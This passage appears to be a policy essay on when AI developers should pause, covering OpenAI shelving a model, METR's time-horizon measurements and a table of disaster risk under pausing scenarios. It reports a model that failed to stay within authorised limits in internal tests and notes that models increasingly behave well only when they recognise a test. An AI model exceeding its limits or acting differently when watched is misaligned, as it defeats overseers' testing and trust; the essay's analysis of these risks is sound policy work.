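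OpenAI came closest to the procedure with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved the release. The warning sign appeared before the public could use the model, and it would be sensible to require a later version to pass the same kind of test before release. But cancelling a release doesn't protect people from harms during testing, such as the July attack.

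### When the tests stop working

A sign is useful only while somebody can measure it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

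Suppose a company had promised to stop when a model's horizon reached 40 hours. Nobody could now tell whether a model had reached that point. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate they would grow from 16 hours to 40 in about four months. Making longer tests takes a lot of work. Having three people each attempt a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

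Models may also distort the results by behaving well only because they recognise a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. A company can allow for both problems by promising to stop if it measures too much danger or can no longer measure it. Otherwise, the company could go ahead when a test stops working, just as it would if the model had passed.

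### When rivals keep going

Anthropic once made roughly the right kind of promise. It pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, so it would have stopped before any harm occurred. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company still paused some work that summer, but whether it will stop now depends partly on how close its rivals are, which doesn't indicate how dangerous its models are.

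Anthropic's defenders can argue that one careful company does no good by stopping while the others continue. That depends on how the others respond. Suppose two companies each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and pausing would cut a company's own chance to 1%.

| What the companies do | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 7.8% |
| One pauses, and the other carries on as before | 5.0% |
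| One pauses, and the other hurries, raising its own risk to 7% | 7.9% |
| Both pause | 2.0% |

If the rival carries on as before, a single company's pause removes more than a third of the danger. The pause would achieve nothing only if the rival responded by taking much bigger risks, perhaps because it gained the other company's customers and saw a chance to win. A company that gives competition as its reason for not pausing should therefore explain why it expects its rivals to become more reckless, not just say that they won't stop.

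Even then, both companies would be safer if both paused, and each might agree to pause if it could check that the other had. Outside inspectors could help them check. A law that applies to every developer, such as the speed limit Amodei later proposed, would also remove the fear of losing customers to a rival that doesn't pause, though only in the countries that pass it.
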